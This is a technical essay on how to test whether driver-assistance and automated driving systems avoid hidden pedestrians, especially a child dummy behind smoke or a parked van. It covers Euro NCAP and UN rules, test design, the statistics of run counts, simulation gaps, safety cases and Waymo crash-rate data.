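Euro NCAP can test glare from another car's headlights on the track. In its published set-ups, a stationary car with dipped headlights is in the next lane while an adult dummy crosses in plain view. Under the scoring system, manufacturers can also claim the headlight layer for the hidden-child scenario, but no published set-up combines headlight glare with a hidden child.

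Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested one production camera and one production radar using the new layers for collisions with cars. In near-total darkness the camera detected targets much less often, while the radar was hardly affected. They concluded that carmakers could meet most of the new requirements by tuning control software instead of fitting more accurate sensors. But they left rain, fog and sun glare for future work, and better sensors would probably help most in those conditions.

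### Are clear-weather tests good enough?

The best argument for testing in clear air is that different laboratories can repeat the test and get comparable results. Artificial fog drifts and can thin between runs, so one car might fail because it met a denser patch. A rating that varied with fog density in this way would be unfair to carmakers and of little use to buyers.

Parked vehicles and other obstructions are also common in real crashes. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes in which a car going straight hit a pedestrian crossing its path. Something obstructed the view in 41% of the 1,017 German cases and in at least 37% of the Swedish insurance cases where the pedestrian's direction was known. In 471 reconstructed German crashes, cars averaged 37 km/h one second before hitting a pedestrian who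 came from the right, which is well within Euro NCAP's speed range. Most of the German cases (72%) happened in daylight, but 57% of the fatal Swedish crashes happened at night, dusk or dawn, which supports testing in the dark as well.

A clear-weather test also provides a baseline. If a car hits the child dummy on a dry road at noon, fog didn't cause the failure, and engineers can fix that problem first.

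Critics reply that manufacturers can tune a car to the published scenarios, and Euro NCAP accepts this. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned this way may be less dependable elsewhere. Adding traffic cones, moving a parked car or partly hiding a pedestrian sharply reduced the response of some cars that had done well in the standard scenarios.

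A system can do well in the standard scenario and fail a slightly harder one because it was already near its limit, so these results don't prove that anyone deliberately tuned a car to the test. For example, many cars did worse when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction and the planned impact was at the quarter point. By the estimate above, moving the impact there from the middle cuts the warning time by about a third of a second. Roadside cones don't reduce the warning time, so a large drop in performance when cones are added is better evidence that a system depends on the exact look of the test scene.

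Researchers disagree about which changes matter most. Palao and colleagues found that changing the target's speed, direction or starting point caused large drops more often than changing the surroundings did. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, a summary of the Swedish project that helped design the pedestrian variants, reports that the surroundings had the greatest effect. The early research tested so few cars that differences between them could explain the disagreement.

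Random checks make it harder to tune a car to the tests, because the manufacturer doesn't know which combinations the laboratory will choose. But Euro NCAP also publishes the variants, so a company can prepare for all of them. Adriano Palao, who manages this work at Euro NCAP, told Autonomous Vehicle International that its tests "can barely scratch the surface" of the situations on real roads.

Palao and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on manufacturers' evidence makes the programme less independent, and describe this reliance as temporary. From 2029, Euro NCAP aims to assess cars across wider ranges of conditions, which could include lighting and weather effects. It expects this to require more simulation and real-world driving. Simulated fog would not drift unpredictably, but only a comparison with real sensors in real fog could show whether it was accurate.

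### Results for hidden pedestrians

The early robustness research on real cars gives colour-coded results instead of collision rates, so it can't show how often cars hit a hidden child. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision rate, but from a simulation of CPNC-50, an older Euro NCAP scenario. Euro NCAP's version hides a child, but the simulation apparently used an adult. The simulated car used a camera and a standard detector, and had to detect the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, about 0.3 s of video, before it could brake.

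The car avoided the pedestrian in 66% of runs at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h. At 55 km/h it detected the pedestrian too late for braking to prevent the collision. With data from either of two roadside cameras that had a clear view of the pedestrian, the car avoided every collision.

These figures are a poor guide to how a particular production car would perform. A better detector could react sooner, while a child would be harder to detect than an adult. The roadside result also depends on the data reaching the car almost immediately and on a camera being in the right place.

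### What the UN rules leave to manufacturers

A rating compares cars that are already legal to sell. Many countries outside the United States require an authority to approve a vehicle before it can be sold, often under UN regulations. Three sets of UN rules cover systems that do some or all of the driving.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it, but only if nothing obstructs the view. That limit is reasonable for a motorway system, since people rarely step out from behind parked vans on motorways. Approval under this regulation is therefore not evidence that a car can avoid hidden children on city streets.

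The regulation is more demanding about sensor limits. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and that distance must be at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also detect weather that shortens this range and compensate for it, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This comes closer to the smoke problem than any test in the table above, because the system has to detect that its range has shortened. But the manufacturer designs the response and explains it to the authority, and the regulation sets no fog density in which the response must be shown to work.

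UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, the category in which the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system. A manufacturer whose system can't recognise smoke would have to justify this to the authority on the grounds that the driver can respond. That argument is stronger for smoke, which a driver can usually see coming, than for a child behind a van, whom neither the driver nor the sensors can see.

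Because fully automated driving can't rely on a driver, the new UN rules require the manufacturer's safety case to cover the car both inside its operational design domain and when it leaves it. An authority can therefore ask about a combination that no standard test covers, such as a child behind a van on a smoky street. The manufacturer also largely chooses which scenarios to present and how much evidence to collect for each, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about similar cars. A good Euro NCAP score could form part of that evidence, but only for emergency braking on a dry road with at least 1 km of visibility.

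## Designing a test that catches hidden-obstacle failures

To find out why a car hit a dummy behind smoke, testers need comparison runs, measurements of the smoke and a record of what the car did at each moment. No official track test described above puts a child dummy behind smoke, so the distances and limits in this section are proposals.

The test needs a straight closed road with a child dummy standing in the lane. Smoke covers the road from 80 m before the dummy to 10 m beyond it. The driving system approaches at 50 km/h and is free to slow down, whereas Euro NCAP's laboratories hold the car's speed until its safety system intervenes. At a steady 50 km/h, the car would spend almost six seconds in the smoke before reaching the dummy. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, the car needs 19 m to stop.

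### Four matched conditions

Testers repeat the same approach with and without smoke, and with and without the dummy. The table shows how five invented cars might behave.

| Invented car | Clear, no dummy | Clear, dummy | Smoke, no dummy | Smoke, dummy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps 50 km/h | Stops | Keeps 50 km/h | Hits dummy | Misses the child in smoke and does not slow for poor visibility |
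| B | Keeps 50 km/h | Stops | Keeps 50 km/h | Stops | Detects the child through smoke but does not slow for poor visibility |
| C | Keeps 50 km/h | Stops | Slows to 20 km/h | Stops | Slows for poor visibility, then detects the child at short range |
| D | Keeps 50 km/h | Stops | Stops before the smoke | Stops before the smoke | Declines to enter, or mistakes the smoke for a solid object |
| E | Keeps 50 km/h | Hits dummy | Keeps 50 km/h | Hits dummy | Cannot stop for this dummy even in clear air |

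Comparing the two clear runs shows whether the car responds to the dummy at all. Car E doesn't, so its collision with the dummy in smoke can't be attributed to the smoke. The two runs without a dummy show how the car responds to smoke alone, and the two smoke runs show whether the dummy changes its behaviour. A test with only the run that has both smoke and a dummy would pass cars B, C and D, although B would be dangerous whenever its radar missed someone.

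Car A may have failed to recognise the smoke, or recognised it and kept its speed anyway. Testers can use its logs or dashboard alerts to tell which happened. To find out why car D braked, they can add a run in smoke thin enough to see through. A car that measures visibility should drive through it, while one that mistakes smoke for a wall may brake again.

Everything else has to stay the same across the conditions. If a motorised platform carries the dummy, the runs without a dummy should include the empty platform, because the car might brake for the platform. The smoke generators should stay beside the road in the clear runs too. Testers should mix the order of the conditions, so that a change in sunlight or brake temperature doesn't affect only one of them.

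### Adding a parked van

A second set of runs replaces the smoke with a parked van. The dummy must walk because a stationary dummy behind the van would never enter the car's path. Using Euro NCAP's 1 m gap and child speed of 5 km/h makes the results easier to compare with existing results.

The van runs need their own controls. In one, the van is there but no dummy emerges, which shows whether the car slows for the hidden area. In another, the van is removed and the dummy follows the same path with the same timing. Like OnCue's paired runs, this shows whether the car would have stopped if it could have seen the dummy earlier.

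*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) recommends testing for false alarms in every scenario, for example with a pedestrian who emerges but never enters the crossing. Here, the dummy could walk to the edge of the lane and stop. A car may reasonably slow down, but if it made an emergency stop every time, it would be hard to use on a busy street.

Testers should then combine the van and the smoke, because a car that passes with each separately may still fail with both. For example, a radar that detects a child standing alone in smoke may miss a child beside the van.

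### Making repeatable smoke and fog

Indoor chambers offer the best control over fog. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes one at Cerema, a French public research agency, where high-pressure nozzles produce water droplets similar in size to those in natural fog. The researchers created fog with a visibility of 10 m and let it clear to more than 300 m over about ten minutes. For *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), researchers used the same chamber to hold fog at a chosen visibility, with either small or large droplets. Their targets included a child mannequin.

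Fog chambers are better suited to testing sensors than whole cars. Cerema's original chamber is only about 30 m long, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 m to stop. Cerema planned to open a larger facility in October 2024. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* describes tests in a hall with 1,260 m² of space for fog tests, but both the car and the dummy were stationary. Testers can use a chamber to measure how far away each sensor detects the dummy, then use a track to see what the moving car does.

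On the track, a row of generators on the upwind side can feed the smoke bank. Even a gentle crosswind of 1 m/s would carry smoke across a 3.5 m lane in 3.5 seconds, so the generators have to run throughout the approach. A long tent would keep out the wind, but its walls could change the lighting and radar echoes, so the clear runs would have to take place in the tent too.

A transmissometer measures density by shining light through the smoke to a receiver a known distance away. If L is that distance and T is the fraction of light that arrives, then

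MOR = L · ln(0.05)/ln(T) ≈ −3L/ln(T)

If 37% of the light crosses 10 m of smoke, the meteorological optical range (MOR) is 30 m. One instrument isn't enough for an 80 m bank of smoke, because smoke is patchy. If the MOR is 10 m over half the distance between the car and the dummy and 50 m over the other half, the readings average 30 m, but the dummy looks as faint as it would in uniform smoke with an MOR of about 17 m. Testers have to convert each reading to an extinction coefficient, 3/MOR, before averaging.

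Instruments should stand just outside the car's path, at the height of the dummy's chest and at the height of the car's sensors, because smoke can be thicker at one height than another. When Ladstaedter and colleagues burned a car tyre in a tunnel, the laser scanner could still detect the bottom of a 2 m target while the top was disappearing into rising smoke.

A small change in fog density can noticeably change the result. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* tested a standard camera detector on 100 pedestrians in Cerema's chamber, with the fog set to a visibility of 23 m. The detector scored 0.59 out of 1 at 23 m, 0.54 at 22 m and 0.64 at 24 to 26 m. Testers therefore need to decide which runs they will accept before they see any results, for example only those within 1 m of a 23 m target. Otherwise they could discard an unwelcome collision by saying the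 fog density was wrong.

### Why stage smoke may not stand in for fire smoke

Two kinds of smoke with the same MOR may affect a lidar differently. Suo-Anttila, Gill and Gritzo (2003), in *Comparison of Actual and Simulated Smoke for the Certification of Smoke Detectors*, compared real and artificial smoke for testing detectors in aircraft cargo holds. They sampled smoke from flaming suitcases, resin cakes and jet fuel, and obtained data on artificial smoke from manufacturers and an earlier study. They then calculated how strongly each gram of particles would weaken light.

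| Smoke | Extinction at 0.5 µm | Extinction at 1 µm | Share due to scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from flaming fires | About 9 m²/g | About 3 m²/g | Up to 30% |
| Artificial smoke, 0.3 µm droplets | About 5 m²/g | Below 1 m²/g | All |
| Artificial smoke, 0.66 µm droplets | About 9 m²/g | Below 3 m²/g | All |

These droplets are smaller than the typical stage-smoke sizes given earlier, and they let through much more near-infrared than visible light. Suppose testers make fire smoke and the finest artificial smoke equally dense to the eye, with an MOR of 30 m. By these figures, a laser pulse with a wavelength of about 1 µm, travelling to a dummy 20 m away and back, would keep roughly 26% of its energy in the fire smoke but at least 45% in the artificial smoke. A car could therefore pass the test in artificial smoke because its lidar had an easier task than it would in fire smoke.

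Artificial smoke can also make the test harder because it may scatter more light back to the sensors, causing false echoes in the lidar or headlight glare in the camera.

The smoke machine and its settings also affect particle size. Suo-Anttila and colleagues report average droplet diameters of about 0.15 µm on one machine's thinnest settings and 0.29 µm on its standard setting. *Characterization of Smoke Machines in Testing Aircraft Smoke Detectors* (Emami, 2018) found that an oil-based machine produced much smaller particles than a water-based one and triggered detectors when the smoke was much thinner. A test report should therefore give the machine, fluid, settings and measured particle sizes. Testers should also measure transmission directly at the lidar's wavelength and in the thermal camera's band.

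Artificial smoke is cool, so it can't reproduce the very hot smoke that briefly blinded the thermal camera used by Ladstaedter and colleagues. They also concluded from preliminary tests that cold smoke could not reproduce a real fire, partly because hot smoke rises and spreads unevenly.

Burning a tyre for every run would be dangerous and hard to repeat. In the first tunnel test, the laser scanner's range fell from about 65 m to less than 15 m in three minutes. The scanner reached about 5 m further than the ordinary camera in that test, but in the second it lost the targets slightly before the camera did. Testers could use artificial smoke for the driving runs and compare it with smoke from a few real fires, recorded by the sensors of a parked car. If a sensor did much worse in real smoke than in artificial smoke, a pass on the track would not apply to fire scenes.

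### A dummy for every sensor

A child dummy should look like a child to the camera, return a similar radar echo and give off similar heat. An unheated dummy could make a good thermal camera fail, while one heated well above skin temperature would make the test too easy. 4activeSystems' *4activeHT* (2024) describes a heated cover with separate controls for the head, torso, arms, hands and legs. The company also lists static and articulated heated child dummies. FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* recommends heated dummies for future tests with thermal cameras. FLIR sells thermal cameras and would benefit from such tests, but the recommendation is sound.

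Testers can check the dummy by comparing it with real children of similar size standing at measured distances from a parked car. The comparison should include radar echoes from several angles and the surface temperature of skin and clothes. Fog can wet and cool the dummy, and repeated impacts can change its radar echo, so testers should repeat the checks during the programme.

One dummy in one outfit may give a misleading result. In the PAVIN study, the detection score could be off by about 30% when only one or two pedestrians were used, and the researchers recommended at least 15 different ones. In fog with a visibility of 23 m, the detection score was 0.64 for pedestrians without bulky accessories and 0.39 for those carrying large objects such as an open umbrella. A track test doesn't need 15 dummies, because testers can change one dummy's coat, bag and pose, and use the chamber to find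 out which combinations are hardest to detect.

### What to measure

The video should show whether the car hit the dummy, but explaining the result requires the measurements below. NHTSA requested several of them from Tesla.

| Measurement | How to define it |
|---|---|
| Speed on entering the smoke | Speed when the front bumper reaches the first instrument that reads below a set visibility |
| Time to recognise degradation | Time from that point until the car's log records poor visibility (negative if it does so earlier) |
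| Warning time | Time from the alert until the car would reach the dummy's position at constant speed |
| Detection distance | Distance at which the car first detects the dummy and keeps tracking it, with the distance of classification listed separately |
| Impact speed | Speed at first contact, or zero if the car avoids the dummy |
| Needless braking | Number, strength and duration of braking events with no dummy and no need to slow for visibility |

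Every device has to use the same clock. Ladstaedter and colleagues found that their laser scanner's clock was about 18 seconds out, and even after correction the times were accurate only to half a second. At 50 km/h, a half-second error misplaces the car by 7 m.

The smoke can also interfere with the measurements. *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* reports that a mapping system could not provide a reliable reference position in heavy smoke. Satellite positioning should work better on an open track, but an indoor test would need another system that doesn't depend on light.

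Independent testers who don't have access to the car's logs can still measure speed, braking and alerts with their own equipment, but they can't tell exactly when the software recognised the smoke or the child. A manufacturer that wants credit for that recognition should supply the logs.

In a smoke test, the car may also warn that smoke has blocked its cameras. That warning is a result, so testers should keep the run. By contrast, under its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, NHTSA does not test a car while the car's malfunction light is on or anything obstructs its sensors. That makes sense for an ordinary brake test, which mud on a lens would spoil.

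### Pass rules for two kinds of system

A driver-assistance system can pass by warning the driver in time to stop. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 47 m to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the dummy at that speed. If the smoke begins 80 m before the dummy, the system has about 2.4 seconds after the car enters it to recognise the problem and alert the driver. If the system has already slowed the car to 30 km/h, the driver needs only 25 m to stop.

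An automated driving system (ADS) has no driver to warn, so it must avoid the child dummy on its own. The rules should state in advance that it may brake, steer around the dummy or stay out of the smoke, because an ADS might not behave like a car with emergency braking. Zoox told NHTSA that, with some lane markings, an ADS might drive around the obstruction in a brake test instead of stopping.

| Condition | Driver assistance passes if | ADS passes if |
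|---|---|---|
| Clear, no dummy | It neither brakes hard nor gives a false visibility alert | It does not brake hard without cause |
| Clear, dummy | It avoids the dummy | It avoids the dummy |
| Thick smoke, no dummy | It alerts the driver early enough to stop before the dummy's position | It slows enough to stop within its measured detection distance, or stops safely before the smoke |
| Thick smoke, dummy | It gives the same timely alert | It does not touch the dummy |
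| Thin smoke, no dummy | It gives no urgent alert and does not brake hard | It drives through at a suitable speed |

For driver assistance, testers should also report whether the car would have hit the dummy without help from the driver. A timely alert followed by a collision at 50 km/h is much worse than the same alert followed by a stop. A trained test driver can hold off reacting to the alert to see what the system does, but testers need a separate study to find out whether ordinary drivers notice the alert and react within 2.5 seconds.

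The speed limit in smoke without a dummy keeps the ADS from passing because of a lucky detection. If the car first detects the dummy at 10 m, it should travel no faster than about 33 km/h in the same smoke. An ADS that stops outside the smoke can pass without detecting the dummy. That pass would be evidence that it stays out of thick smoke, but not that it can detect a child in smoke. Stopping abruptly in a live lane is also dangerous, so the rules should cover how hard the car brakes, whether it uses its hazard lights and where it stops.

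### How many runs are enough

The Dawn Project's Tesla hit the dummy in all eight runs in Austin. If the true strike rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of eight strikes is p⁸. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.69, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true strike rate in that set-up is about 69%.

Showing that strikes are rare takes many more runs. If a car hits the dummy 5% of the time, its chance of avoiding the dummy in all n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A tester therefore needs 59 runs without a strike to show, with 95% confidence, that the strike rate is below 5%.

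| Strike rate to rule out | Runs needed with no strikes | Runs needed with one strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even a good car can fail the no-strike rule. A car with a true strike rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a strike. If testers plan 93 runs and allow one strike, the same car's chance of passing rises to 76%. They have to choose the rule before they begin. If they plan 59 runs and add 34 after a strike, a poor car gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

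Runs in the same smoke on the same afternoon may not be independent. If m runs share a session and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs is worth roughly

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten runs per session and a correlation of 0.2 between runs in the same session, 59 runs provide about as much evidence as 21 independent ones. If none of the 59 ended in a strike, the test would rule out only strike rates above about 13%. Spreading the runs over more days would give stronger evidence than adding runs to one afternoon.

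Comparing conditions can take fewer runs if the difference is large. If the car avoids the dummy in all four clear runs and hits it in all four smoke runs, chance alone would produce that split only 1 time in 70. But if it hits the dummy once in ten clear runs and five times in ten smoke runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 7% of the time. Measuring the car's speed and detection distance in each run can reveal a difference in fewer runs than counting strikes.

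### Finding where the car begins to fail

Results from even 59 successful runs apply only to the speeds, smoke and dummy positions tested. To find the car's limits, testers should first vary one condition at a time. With smoke at an MOR of 30 m, they might start at 30 km/h, then raise the set speed by 5 km/h after each success and lower it by the same amount after each hit. The runs soon cluster around the speed at which the car hits the dummy about half the time.

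A 50% strike rate is far too high to be a safety limit. If testers raise the speed only after three successes in a row, the runs cluster around a strike rate of about 21%. They can then choose a clearly lower speed for the 59 confirming runs. The car may slow down by itself, so testers should report both the set speed and the speed the car chose.

The same method works for density. At the 19 m stopping distance from 50 km/h, the dummy keeps about 32% of its contrast when the MOR is 50 m, 15% when it is 30 m and 2% when it is 15 m. These three densities should cover a useful range for a camera. The PAVIN study found that a visibility of 10 m was too severe for comparing ordinary cameras, because the detector's score on a more lenient measure fell from 0.85 at 23 m to 0.27 at 10 m.

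For a walking dummy, testers should also vary how long before a collision the car can first detect it. One, two and three seconds would be a good start. A longer warning doesn't always make the test easier. In OnCue, one planner passed ahead of the cyclist with one second of warning but crashed with three. Testers should therefore include some runs with warning times well within the range thought to be safe, where another failure may appear.

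### What simulation can add

Testers can simulate thousands of combinations of speed, density and timing, and use the results to choose the most informative ones for the track. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways simulation can mislead. The car may pass in simulation but fail in reality, which creates false confidence. It may also fail only in simulation, so engineers waste time on faults in the simulator.

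Testers can measure both errors by running the same software in the same situations in simulation and on the track. The invented results below cover 100 pairs of runs.

| Invented example | Track: strike | Track: no strike |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: strike | 12 | 8 |
| Simulation: no strike | 6 | 74 |

The simulation matches the track result in 86% of pairs, but a developer who relied on it would miss six of the 18 strikes that occurred on the track. Testers should also compare detection distance and speed, since the simulated car might avoid the dummy for the wrong reason.

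Researchers rarely have all the evidence they need to compare simulated tests with real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Three studies used an atmospheric test chamber. Two simulators may produce matching results that both differ from those on the track, and repeating a simulation many times cannot remove an error in its model of smoke.

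A detector can score differently in simulated fog than in chamber fog, even when the simulation looks convincing. The PAVIN researchers tested this by adding computer-generated fog to clear images. The detector scored 0.56 in the chamber's fog and 0.50 in simulated fog set to the visibility recorded for each image. Simulating a fixed visibility of 23 m gave 0.51, so small changes in density did not explain the difference. The researchers suspected that it came from how the simulation estimated background brightness.

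That simulation made detection too hard, but another could make it too easy, especially for lidar. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses the range of droplet sizes in fog, instead of the fog's MOR, to calculate how much light it scatters back. A simulator should use the particle sizes measured on the track and reproduce the smoke's patches and drift.

The UN's new rules for automated driving also require manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For the smoke test, the evidence should include paired results near the point of failure, where a small error in the simulated smoke can turn a collision into a pass.

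### Withheld scenarios and software updates

If a manufacturer knows every detail of the test, it can tune a car to recognise the specific dummy and smoke used. Testers should publish the range of speeds, smoke densities, clothing and positions but keep some exact combinations secret. They can choose these at random, within safety limits, and seal the list before the first run. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the list would let outsiders check later that nobody had changed it.

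NHTSA's emergency-braking rule already leaves some test details open. Where the rule allows "any" value in a range, the agency can choose which one to test. For example, it can use a road with no lane markings or with one or two lines of any colour. Bosch and Zoox asked for more specific markings, but NHTSA refused because real roads vary and it wants manufacturers to design for that variation. This gives manufacturers fair notice without telling them exactly what the test will be.

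When a car fails a test, engineers need enough detail to fix the problem. Testers can give them the full record and then remove that scenario from the secret set. They can rerun the original scenario to check the repair and use new ones to see whether the car has improved more generally.

The car also needs retesting after software updates. An update that reduces needless braking might raise the threshold for recognising smoke, so the car would hit children it used to avoid. Replaying old sensor recordings through the new software can catch some of these changes cheaply. But a recording can't show what the car would have seen if it had braked earlier or taken a different path, so testers still need simulation and some new track runs.

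The amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new navigation voice needs no smoke test, but changes to detection, visibility thresholds, sensor fusion or speed planning should trigger a rerun of the four conditions and some new withheld scenarios. To keep claiming a strike rate below 5%, the manufacturer needs another 59 successful runs or a good argument that the earlier runs still apply.

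### Cost, severity and timid driving

The full test would take about 28 hours on the track, at ten minutes a run. Ten runs for each of the eight combinations of smoke, van and dummy would make 80, finding the limits might take another 30, and the confirming runs would add 59, for a total of 169. Repeating runs because of bad smoke or new software would take more time.

Testers can reduce the cost by running the most revealing conditions first. A car that hits the dummy in the first confirming run has already failed the no-strike rule, and one with a 50% strike rate would fail after two runs on average. Small campaign groups may still be unable to afford 59 runs, but they would learn much more from four runs in each of the four conditions than from 16 runs with smoke and a dummy.

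Manufacturers may also object that the smoke is unrealistically thick. That would be a fair criticism if the rules required a camera to detect a child through smoke that no camera could see through, but these rules let driver assistance warn the driver instead, and let an ADS slow down or stay out of the smoke. Tests in thick smoke are useful because cars may encounter it at fires, but the report should state the smoke's density so that readers don't mistake the result for performance in ordinary mist.

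The most serious objection is that the test could reward a car for stopping whenever it is unsure. One planner that Luo and colleagues tested avoided nearly every collision but also braked in every empty scene. Such a car would fail the runs in clear air and thin smoke. Testers should also publish how long each car took on the empty runs, because a car that crawls through light mist could pass without braking hard.

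Track runs can't rule out occasional needless braking. A car that completes 59 empty runs without braking needlessly could still do so on almost one run in 20, which would be intolerable on a daily commute. Detecting rarer errors requires long drives on ordinary roads, with the same software and visibility thresholds as in the smoke tests.

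## How far test results can support a claim that a car is safe

If a car avoids the dummy in all 59 confirming runs, testers can be 95% confident that its strike rate in that set-up is below 5%. A company that wants to put the car on public roads has to support a much broader claim, covering every child, street and kind of smoke the car might meet. The table shows what else is needed to support that broader claim.

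| Inference | Evidence it needs | How hidden obstacles weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| From this dummy to children in smoke | Runs with varied dummies, timing and smoke, plus comparisons with real children and real fires | A slightly denser patch of smoke can turn a pass into a strike |
| From children in smoke to the whole operational design domain (ODD) | A list of the situations in the ODD, with a good reason to think it is complete | The car's own recordings leave out people its sensors never detected |
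| From the ODD to overall risk | The frequency, strike rate and severity of each situation | The worst encounters are too rare to count on the road |

Nobody can test every situation in the ODD. Four smoke densities, three kinds of light, five hiding places and four speeds make 240 combinations, and 59 runs of each would take almost 2,400 hours at ten minutes a run. The developer has to argue that results carry over to untested combinations, for instance because strikes become steadily more common as smoke thickens. Such patterns don't always hold. In OnCue, one planner crashed more often when warnings were longer.

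To get from the ODD to overall risk, the developer adds up the situations:

R = Σ fᵢ · pᵢ · sᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often the car meets situation i per mile, pᵢ is the chance that it hits someone, and sᵢ is how severe the injuries would be. A track test measures only pᵢ. Suppose 59 runs show that the car hits a child in smoke less than 5% of the time. If the fleet meets a child in smoke once every 10 million miles, it will have fewer than one such collision per 200 million miles. If it meets one every 100,000 miles, the limit is one per 2 million miles. How reassuring the test result is therefore depends on fᵢ.

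### How a hidden child can drop out of the dataset

A dataset requirement can exclude children who are mostly hidden before track testing begins. In their paper on dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues give an example requirement that no pedestrian in the labelled images be more than 70% hidden. In their test cases, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails.

A child standing behind a parked car, with only head and shoulders visible above the bonnet, could easily be hidden beyond this limit. Suppose a detector finds 98% of pedestrians below the limit but only 20% of those above it. In a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them above the limit, it finds 941, or 94.1%. If the developer removes those 50, the score rises to 98%, and the results no longer include the 40 heavily hidden people the detector missed.

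A limit makes sense because people can't reliably label a child from a few pixels of hair, and bad labels can train a detector to classify hedges as children. The limit matters little when a child walks out from behind a van. At 5 km/h, a child measuring 30 cm from front to back goes from fully hidden to 30% visible in less than a tenth of a second. The limit matters much more when a child waits behind a bonnet for several seconds before stepping out, because the car could use that time to slow down.

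Under ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles that the paper follows, verification confirms that a dataset meets its written requirements, and validation confirms that it suits its intended use. A dataset with no child more than 70% hidden would pass verification under the example requirement, but it should fail validation for a car that will drive past schools, because under the standard datasets should also cover safety-critical scenarios. The developer could keep the 70% limit for training images and test the detector separately on heavily hidden people.

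Smoke recordings are scarce, so it is tempting to reuse them. If frames from one smoke run go into both the training set and the test set, the detector is tested on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on, and its score is a poor guide to how well it will work in new smoke. Abbaspour and colleagues list splitting consecutive video frames between datasets as a common way of violating the datasets' independence.

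### A safety-case fragment for smoke

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, calls for developers to produce a safety case. It sets out what the case must address but gives no pass mark for the car's driving, so the developer must choose and defend its claims. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine a claim, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to characterise and manage defeaters. The table shows part of an invented safety case for a driverless robotaxi.

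| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In smoke, the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance at which it can detect a child |
| Argument | The car continuously estimates that distance, and the planner limits its speed to match |
| Evidence about the estimate | At three smoke densities on a track, the estimate was within 10% of the distance at which the car detected a child dummy |
| Evidence about the driving | The car kept to its speed limit in every smoke run and avoided the dummy in all 59 confirming runs |
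| Defeater | All the smoke was artificial, and the car may overestimate its detection distance in smoke from a fire |

This defeater could be serious. By the stopping formula used earlier, a car that estimates its detection distance at 20 m will drive at up to about 52 km/h. If smoke from a burning vehicle has cut the true distance to 12 m, a car travelling at that speed will hit the child at about 41 km/h. More successful runs in the same artificial smoke would not remove the doubt.

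The developer could compare the car's estimates of how far it can detect obstacles in smoke with distances measured in smoke from real fires. If the estimates are always too high by a similar amount, the planner can allow for the error. If the error is unpredictable, the developer has to narrow the claim, perhaps to say that the car stops before it enters any thick smoke. The developer would then need evidence that the car recognises smoke from far enough away to stop. Zoox had to improve its car's ability to recognise smoke after one of its robotaxis drove into a fire scene.

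Under UL 4600, developers should also keep checking their claims after deployment, using measurements called safety performance indicators. One useful indicator would be how often a car in smoke first detects an object much closer than the estimated detection distance. This could reveal a bad estimate before anyone is hurt, but it would not count objects the car never detects.

Complete safety cases exist for simpler systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. The safety case format makes an argument easier to challenge, but someone still has to think of the right objections, or defeaters. A team that has only worked with stage smoke may not list fire smoke as a defeater, so the developer should have outsiders review the case.

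### What fleet crash rates can settle

Counting real crashes avoids much of this argument, because the count includes hazards that nobody thought to test. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

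Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% below the human rate. Companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers would not, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result, because Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate. People also fail to report about half of their crashes, so the human rate is probably too low.

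The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers in ordinary driving in those cities. The advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

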